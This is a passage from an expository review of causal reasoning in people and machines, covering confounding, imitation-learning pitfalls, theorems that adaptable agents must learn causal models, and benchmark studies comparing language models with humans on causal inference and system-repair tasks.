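A person can often choose the right action without predicting its effect accurately. If compost doubles a tomato crop and extra water raises it by a tenth, a gardener who greatly underestimates both effects will still choose compost, as long as she thinks it helps more than water.

People can sometimes skip the full calculation. Someone who knows only which variables are possible causes and which is the effect could pick the cause with which the effect occurred most often, without working out the rest of the graph or the strength of its links. If the gardener had treated a few beds with compost and a few others with extra water, the gardener could also have arrived at compost by choosing whatever the best beds had received.

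Such a rule doesn't require the do-operator, but it fails where confounding is strong enough to change the ranking of the options. In the earlier example, where doctors gave a drug mainly to severe cases, anyone who followed the rule would refuse a drug that helps. So a person still needs to know something about the causal graph to tell whether the rule is safe to use.

A wrong graph can also change the data a person learns from. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by the economist Ran Spiegler, in which someone mistakes a harmless symptom for the cause of a disease. The disease reddens the skin, and a supplement hides the redness without affecting the disease. A person who never takes the supplement sees redness and disease occur together and concludes that removing the redness would help. Once they take it every day, they never see redness, so they find no connection between redness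 and the disease and conclude that the supplement is useless. Spiegler's theory predicts that such a person will end up taking it some of the time.

Ambuehl and Huang tested this in a 2025 experiment. Participants' choices changed in the directions the theory predicts, but by much less than it predicts. Their beliefs didn't fit the theory either. Someone who thinks the supplement works only by removing redness should also think it makes no difference among people with equally red skin. Participants' beliefs violated this, and even a mixture of several graphs could not account for them.

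## What an AI system can learn about causes from records

Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Lange and Kording use this example to explain why more data of the same kind doesn't help a machine learn about causes. A system trained on the hours and grades of a million students would predict grades well, but it might advise a struggling student to work less, because the records don't show that able students finish sooner.

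Pearl has long argued that this limit applies to most of machine learning. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2018 passage in which he says that a system stays on the level of seeing, no matter which property of its data it optimizes, if it does so "while making no reference to the world outside the data". His claim is the causal hierarchy theorem applied to machine learning.

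### Causal parrots

Language models learn by predicting text, yet they answer many causal questions correctly, which makes them look like a counterexample. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that such models only repeat causal facts that people have written down.

One of their examples concerns chocolate. Countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates per person, presumably because wealth increases both. Suppose that half of all countries are rich, that half of the rich ones eat a lot of chocolate, and that half of the rich ones, independently, win many prizes. Poor countries do neither. Then half of the chocolate-eating countries win many prizes, but making a country chosen at random eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of winning many at a quarter, the overall rate. Records of chocolate and prizes alone don't show which of these numbers is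 the right prediction for such an intervention, but a sentence saying that wealth explains both would.

A language model learns to predict sentences that state causal facts like any other text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the fact. They compare the model to a person who has read in an encyclopedia that air gets colder with altitude but has never measured it.

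The conjecture is hard to test because someone would have to trace each answer to its source, which Zečević and colleagues concede may be infeasible. One of their own results also fits it poorly. When they asked models six questions about causal chains made of invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 had presumably seen many other arguments of the form "A causes B and B causes C, so A causes C", but applying that pattern to new words is more than reciting facts.

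### Text records what people did

"Observational" is used here in its technical sense, for data from a system in which nobody set any of the variables. The table of hours and grades is observational, but a report of a drug trial is not, even for a reader who took no part in the trial. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that scientific text is full of statements about do(x), such as a textbook's statement that intervening on the middle one of three linked oscillators disconnects the two at the ends.

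The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio pointed out, in reply to Pearl's essay *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), that a learner's data can include changes that the learner or other agents made. Pearl answered that a learner also needs a suitable template to organize what it sees, and that a baby and a chimpanzee given the same experiences would come to understand the world differently.

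In an interview with Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl said that he had overlooked the possibility that training text would itself contain causal information, and that the restrictions of the three levels therefore no longer held. He still thought that ChatGPT, as it was in early 2023, had no causal model of its own. He said it could be prompted toward the right answer about a firing squad but would need the same help again with a problem about inoculations that had the same structure.

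A model may not learn much from interventions even when its training data include them. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) reports a test in simulated worlds where X increases Y but the two are negatively correlated, as in Simpson's paradox. Models did not get better overall at telling whether X increases or decreases Y as the share of interventional data in training rose from none to all. Their scores at the six levels were 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

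### Copying without knowing why

Recordings of people at work are full of deliberate actions, but they don't show why people acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two identical networks learn to drive by copying a human. The first network's input includes the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network's input includes only the road. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

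An example shows why training doesn't catch this mistake. Suppose that in every 200 video frames the driver brakes for 20 frames in a row, and that the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it matches 99% of the recording. But a car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light stays off until somebody presses the pedal.

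Braking turns on the light, so switching on the light by hand would not make the human driver brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the confounder. The hazard makes the driver brake now, which turns on the light, and it also makes the driver keep braking.

This also happens with less obvious clues. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game where one network received the car's recent positions and another did not. The network with this history predicted the expert's actions better in new recordings, but when the networks drove, it had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

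Their remedy is to find out which variables the expert responds to. Ten variables have 1,024 possible subsets. They train one network to drive using any subset, by hiding a random selection of variables each time. Then they let it drive with different subsets and see which work, or ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Both are interventions, because they create situations the expert's own driving would not have produced.

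The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes cars that learn to stay stopped because stopped cars usually stay stopped, and robots that repeat their last movement. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix or an expert on call, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

### When a system takes its own actions as evidence

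A system can also go wrong when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A system learns to predict the expert, then plays by doing what it predicts the expert would do, without being told which arm is best.

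Suppose the system pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm (25% against 75%), so the odds that it is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But a system built to predict the expert also counts its own pull as evidence, because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. The combined effect is 6 × 1/3 = 2, so each loss doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best.

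| Losses in a row on arm 3 | Probability that it is best, own pulls counted as evidence | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

The right-hand column comes from the do-operator. In the recordings, an arrow runs from the best arm to the expert's choice. When the system chooses without information about which arm is best, that arrow is gone, so only the result of its choice is evidence about the best arm. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. The version that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on a bad arm in two of the three runs, and in one of them it pulled the same bad arm 19 times. The version that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

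The same problem arises with language models, because their own words become part of the text from which they predict the next ones. The statement that cheeseburgers are on a menu is good evidence if it comes from a person who has read the menu, but no evidence if a model produced it as a guess. A model that only predicts text has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids this. The system chooses an action and sees what follows, but it is scored on how well it predicted what the expert would have done. The method requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is present during training. Recordings alone, however many there are, can't show what the expert would have done after the system chose differently. The problem is small, however, if the system's observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

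### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen and colleagues were the first to show that a system can learn a strategy for experimenting purely from recordings, without practicing for itself, and then use it on causal relations it has never seen. Earlier systems had mostly learned to experiment through their own practice.

The system trained on records of an expert experimenting on many causal graphs, each with five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention given the results. The system learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own during training.

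In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, though confounders could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E came through D. The system ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward, whereas a system that had memorized which variables matter would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had been followed by the highest value of E, or relying on correlations.

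A second version had ten variables, and a cue showed which five were relevant each time. The system learned to test only those five, once each, even for sets that it had never seen tested.

This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, which concerns what observational data can show about the system that produced them. The recordings contained the expert's interventions and their results, so they were not observational. The AI system also learned from them only how to find out whether D affects E, and got the answer from its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues found that it needed those experiments at the test.

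The expert relied only on experiments that the recordings showed, which is probably why the slot-machine problem didn't arise. A system that repeated those experiments had as much information as the expert did. A recording of a doctor who chooses a drug after glancing at a patient would be much less useful, because it would leave out what the doctor saw.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It first saw four worked examples in which only two of these features ever mattered, and then had to handle a case where the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

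All these tasks were small and used variables chosen in advance. In the five-variable task, the expert's experiments also followed a fixed order. Later models need less help. In the nexiom experiment described earlier, GPT-5 chose its own tests and usually found both the objects and the rule, without any worked examples from an expert. Researchers have also begun to train models specifically to propose experiments, as in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*.

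### What an adaptable agent must have learned

We can also infer what a system must have learned from what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The result holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

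The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, an agent bets on whether a lamp is on. It knows that somebody will either turn on the lamp's switch, with probability q, or unplug the lamp. If turning on the switch lights the lamp 80% of the time, the lamp is on with probability 0.8q. A good agent bets on "on" when this is above one half, so its bet changes at q = 0.625. An observer who sees only the bets can work out the 80% by calculating 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. To check whether the switch affects the lamp, the observer can repeat the test with somebody turning the switch off instead of on. If the switch has no effect, the bet will change at the same value of q.

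With enough such tests, the observer can reconstruct the whole graph of all the variables that affect the agent's success, including those the agent never sees. The reconstruction is exact in almost all cases if the agent's decisions are perfect. If the decisions fall slightly short of perfect, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. To judge these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

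The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent copes with changes to every relevant variable and every mixture of such changes, and knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as a bet doesn't affect the lamp.

The last assumption, that decisions do not affect the environment, excludes most of what people mean by acting. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes the result as holding "even under mediation", that is, when decisions do affect the environment. The first assumption is harder to meet, and no one could check it for a real system. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the graph.

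The theorem also supports Pearl's argument about passive data. If adapting well requires a causal model, and the training data don't determine one, then no training method can use those data alone to produce an agent that adapts well, even if it rewards adapting.

### New goals and new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Here a world model is a table of probabilities P for what happens next after each action in each situation. If an agent can achieve goals with up to n steps, and does so at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, an observer can recover each P from its choices with an error of at most

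√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 when the probability is one half. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.14. Longer goals lower this limit, so even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot if it can pursue long goals.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent may need to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which excludes the hidden confounders that cause most of the difficulty in inferring causes from observation. They prove only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it.

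An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose an agent knows how each button on a panel affects two lamps that change at the same moment. It can produce any lamp pattern the buttons allow without knowing whether the first lamp's circuit feeds the second. It needs to know about that connection only when somebody cuts the wire to the first lamp.

### Training on simulated causes

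Real data rarely come with correct answers to causal questions, but a simulator can supply them. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) have a language model write structural causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about it, including questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so a model can't answer from what it has read. Astorga and colleagues also translate the programs into ordinary prose, and reward a model in training when its answers match the program's. Larger causal models and more examples improved performance. The gains carried over to medical questions and to tests written by other researchers. Trained models also did better than larger untrained ones from the same family, and a model could improve by training on simulators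 it had written itself.

A model is more likely to succeed when it builds the simulator step by step. When a small model turned a stroke severity scale into a program, it succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts by adding one variable at a time, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once.

However, Astorga and colleagues give the AI system a full description of the causal system with each question. Training of this kind makes an AI system better at getting from a causal model to an answer, which the do-calculus and Pearl's three steps already cover, but doesn't teach it how to arrive at the causal model.

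A network could instead learn to estimate effects from simulated records alone, with the simulator's true effects as the correct answers. Nobody would need to write down a graph for each new problem, but the choice of simulated worlds would supply the causal assumptions in its place. Suppose the worlds were split evenly between the two tarless populations from earlier, which have the same records although smoking adds 46 percentage points to the cancer rate in one and nothing in the other. A network trained to minimize average squared error would estimate an effect of 23 points, which is wrong for both populations.

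## How language models compare with people on causal tasks

Researchers can give language models the same causal questions that psychologists gave to people and compare the answers. New models come out faster than such studies, so most of the results below are for models that newer ones have replaced.

### Reasoning from a given graph

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* began this line of work by comparing people with four models. GPT-4o and Claude showed explaining away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. They used 11 questions that 48 New York students had answered in a study by Rehder and Waldmann. In every scenario, either of two causes can produce the effect. In a typical question, the effect and one cause are present, and the respondent rates how likely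 the other cause is on a scale from 0 to 100.

The scenarios give no probabilities, so no single answer is correct. Dettki and colleagues instead fitted the noisy-OR equation from Cheng's theory of causal power to each set of answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths of the two causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the probability that something the scenario doesn't mention produces the effect. Fitting means choosing the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the answers, so a high b indicates that a person or model allowed for other causes.

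Most models relied more on the stated causes and less on b than the students did. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier short paper on the same questions, reports that models that explained away strongly and treated the causes as independent had a b of at most 0.1 and causal strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Models that did not had a b between 0.15 and 0.62 and mostly weaker causes.

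These values have a large effect on explaining away. Suppose each cause is present half the time, and the effect has occurred. The table shows the probability that each of two reasoners assigns to the first cause. Both apply the equation and Bayes' rule correctly.

| | Relies on the stated causes (m = 0.9, b = 0.05) | Allows for others (m = 0.5, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Second cause absent | 95% | 64% |
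| Second cause present | 52% | 55% |
| Difference | 43 points | 9 points |

The students' average difference was also 9 points, and 24 of the 30 models and model settings that Dettki compared showed a larger difference. Psychologists usually count such weak explaining away as an error, but it is what correct reasoning produces if many unmentioned things could cause the effect. If a lit lamp on a test bench has only two switches and the second is off, the first is almost certainly on. But a cough has many causes besides the two diseases on a form, so ruling out one disease doesn't make the other nearly certain. The prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, and Dettki notes that a low b is not always best.

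A high b does not justify the students' other deviation. When it is unknown whether the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present should not change how likely the other is, whatever the value of b. The students judged one cause more likely when the other was present, but most models did not. Only a hidden common cause would justify the students' answers, and the scenarios present the causes as independent.

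Irrelevant sentences in the scenario weakened explaining away in many models, and asking the models to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers with or without the extra text, even when random strings of characters replaced the variable names. The students weren't given these versions, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done as well.

On other tasks, models resemble people more closely. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday reasoning questions. The people averaged 71% correct, and people and models tended to fail on the same kinds of question. For example, both did worse with "north of" when it described a painting near a person than when it described distant cities. *Chain versus common cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024) found that three older models shared a human bias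 in judging the strength of causes, but only at settings that made their output more random. So the finding that models mostly avoid human biases applies to common-effect questions and may not extend much beyond them.

### Judging whether a treatment works

The common-effect scenarios state what causes what, whereas in contingency tasks the model has to judge from patient records whether a treatment has any effect. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective").

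| | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 21% |

The models received each full list at once, so unlike people in these experiments, they didn't need to remember earlier patients. Prior medical knowledge doesn't explain the ratings either, since invented treatments for invented diseases were rated at least as high as real ones.

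Carro and colleagues conclude that the models repeat causal language without understanding it, but these ratings are not enough to show that. The scale has the same flaw as the one-sided scales in human experiments. The instructions also called it a scale "from 1 to 100", although the right answer was 0. And if a model took the question to be whether the treatment has any effect at all, some doubt is reasonable. Suppose half of the patients took the treatment and half of each group recovered. By Griffiths and Tenenbaum's formula for causal support, someone who began with even odds should still see about a 31% chance of an effect after 20 patients, and 19% after 100. Gemini's average is not far above that range, but GPT-4o mini's average of 76 is too high under any interpretation of the question.

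The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models were more or less prone to the illusion than people. All three models are long out of date, and none was asked to reason step by step. Calculating the two recovery rates would have shown that they were equal.

### Finding causes by experiment

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. They tested GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller ones. The models did worse when it took both blickets to turn on the machine (an AND rule) than when either one was enough (an OR rule), although a program that always chose the most informative test solved both kinds perfectly. Some models explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

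Poor experiments explained only part of the models' errors. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal program's results, the answers improved, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score on AND rules. In a separate test with ambiguous evidence, most models, like adults in earlier studies, preferred OR rules even after seeing a machine that followed an AND rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from text written by adults.

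Their remedy is to have the model list many explanations, remove the duplicates, give the rest equal weight, and choose tests that eliminate as many as possible. Suppose a model makes 20 proposals, 18 of them OR rules and two of them AND rules. If the 18 include only six different rules and the two AND rules differ, removing duplicates raises the AND share from 10% to 25%. With enough different explanations on the list, the models did as well with AND rules as with OR rules.

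Newer models need this remedy less. GPT-5 usually solved AND problems in Samiei and colleagues' experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every ordinary AND and OR problem in a 2026 study whose instructions named both kinds of rule.

People and models can also fail by testing only cases that fit their current guess. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to find it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes but learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess. People whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

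Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a similar game with models from before 2026, using various hidden rules. The models proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting triples for each fitting one, and those that proposed more contradicting triples tended to find more rules. The researchers also tested two instructions first developed for people, one to try a triple that was the opposite of the last in some respect and the other to look for two complementary rules at once. In the six models that reasoned before answering, the two instructions raised the share of rules found from 42% to 56% on average. In the five that did not, the first raised it from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

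Testing cases that fit a guess can refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess, so doing this isn't always a mistake. A bias toward such tests can't explain all the differences between models. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, although it then proposed far fewer triples that contradicted its guess.

A learner may also have to drop a rule that was correct until recently. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigate a machine that at first needed objects A and B. After several successes, it changed without notice to needing C, D and E. They compared the model alone with two supported versions. One followed a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and verify the answer. The other also had a monitor that checked for signs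 that a rule had stopped working. Each version had 50 runs.

| | Correct in all runs | Correct in runs with tests after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 73% |
| With plan | 68% | 94% |
| With plan and monitor | 90% | 95% |

The plan helped the model find the new rule but did not raise the overall score. In 28% of the runs with the plan alone, the model triggered the change and then answered before testing anything under the new rule. The monitor reduced this to 6%. However, the designers were testing their own company's system. They adopted the measure in the last column after seeing early results, and they built the monitor knowing what kind of surprise the model would face. Neither form of support reliably helped when the machine worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered.

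### Repairing a system without understanding it

In larger problems, a language model can fix a fault's effects without identifying the fault. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. An agent could raise, lower or block any gene and see how three traits responded. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can cancel the fault's effect by acting on a gene further down the causal chain, which leaves the fault in place.

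The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In organisms where experiments could distinguish the true fault from the other candidates, 91% of investigations included at least one experiment that did so, but only 30% of those investigations ended in the right diagnosis. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the complete records of earlier investigations. The models chose the right one of two candidate faults 88% to 100% of the time when the records also listed what each fault predicted for every experiment, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

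In causal inference terms, the models could compare an observed result with two predicted ones but had trouble calculating the result of do(x) under each candidate. This calculation was harder than the questions about sonin and xanthan that students answered, because the agents had no graph of the genes.

Agents made the correct diagnosis 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered the faulty gene, but only 4% of the time when they had changed it in just one direction. Testing in both directions may make the evidence clearer, but agents may also have tested the right gene more thoroughly because it was already their leading candidate.

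Such problems are still difficult for newer models. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including several from the second half of 2026, on simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls, and the model can make up to 15 measurements or experiments before recommending a fix. To pass, it must explain the cause correctly and recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

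| | Fixed and explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% |

If only fixes are counted, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53% of systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed 51%, though it couldn't explain the causes well. The script kept all its data, while the agents had only their latest result and their notes unless they reanalyzed the stored data with code. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

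No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults. If one fault accounts for 60% of the loss and the other for 40%, fixing only the first produces a clear improvement but falls well short of the 90% threshold. The agents rarely recommended fixes for both.

Recovering a whole causal graph is harder still. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents 15 to 50 observations of four to seven variables and let them run a few interventions. The score combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. The PC algorithm, followed by a simple rule for choosing interventions, scored 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32% and GPT-5.4 scored 23%. Graphs drawn at random scored 24%, which is unusually high because the benchmark's graphs are dense. About two-thirds of the arrows that PC proposed were correct, compared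 with just over a third for the models. Sonnet scored slightly higher without interventions (36%) than with them. Deb and colleagues describe these results mainly as a check on the benchmark, and both models now have successors.

*CausalGame* (2026) likewise found no agent that reasoned reliably about hidden influences in games. In one game, agents design drones but see data only from drones that survived. Design and luck both affect survival, so data from the survivors alone gives a distorted picture of which designs work.

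### Formal questions

Two benchmarks from 2023 test causal inference with written problems. In CLadder, the model gets a graph and all the probabilities in words and must do the kind of calculation this reference has used for drugs and smoking. In Corr2Cause, the model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows, which takes the kind of reasoning the PC algorithm uses to find common effects. According to Alderete and colleagues, 17 models, including GPT-4, scored near chance on Corr2Cause, and models trained on such problems failed when the problems were changed slightly.

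Those scores are a poor guide to current models. The closest recent evidence is a second part of *ACED*, though its agents draw samples from a simulated system instead of reading the numbers in the question. On the simplest questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% under at least one setup, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 right.

Harder questions involved identifying every cause of a variable, or finding an action that would help one group without harming another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on these with its best setup, compared with 96% for a conventional program designed for such questions.

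Success at answering causal questions doesn't predict success at repairing systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder questions with its best setup but almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra led on repairs but scored no higher than 77% on those questions. A question about whether X affects Y names the two variables to compare, whereas much of the work of repairing a failing greenhouse is choosing which of 25 controls to investigate.

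### Choosing how a system should reason

Strict rule-following is useful when the causal graph is complete by construction, as with a wiring diagram or the rules for a tax credit, because an answer that allows for unmentioned causes would be wrong. For questions about the effects of actions in a known graph with hidden confounders, a model can also pass the graph to the ID algorithm.

A system that diagnoses from an incomplete list of causes needs to allow for causes that aren't listed. Suppose a treatment is worth its risks only if a patient is at least 80% likely to have a certain disease. In the table of two reasoners, once the second cause is ruled out, one reasoner puts the first cause at 95% and the other puts it at 64%. If 40% of people with neither listed disease have the symptom, and each disease produces it half the time, 64% is correct. A system that reasoned like the first reasoner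 would treat every patient who had the symptom but not the second disease, and 36 of every 100 treated would not have the first disease either. If records of people with neither disease exist, a designer can reduce this risk by telling the system how common the symptom is among them. Dettki and colleagues did not test how well models use such a number.

Letting a system run experiments makes sense when they are safe, easy to undo and require few resources, especially if the existing records probably omit a confounder. The agent studies suggest that the system should keep a full record, write down before each test what result it would expect under each possible cause, and try changing a suspected cause in both directions. A simple script is a useful comparison, since it may find working fixes about as often as the system does.

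Whether the system also has to identify the true cause depends on what happens after the repair. Suppose a stuck valve makes a greenhouse four degrees too hot, and the system corrects the temperature by adding cooling. A test that measured only temperature would count this as a success. But if somebody later frees the valve without knowing about the added cooling, the greenhouse will be four degrees too cold.
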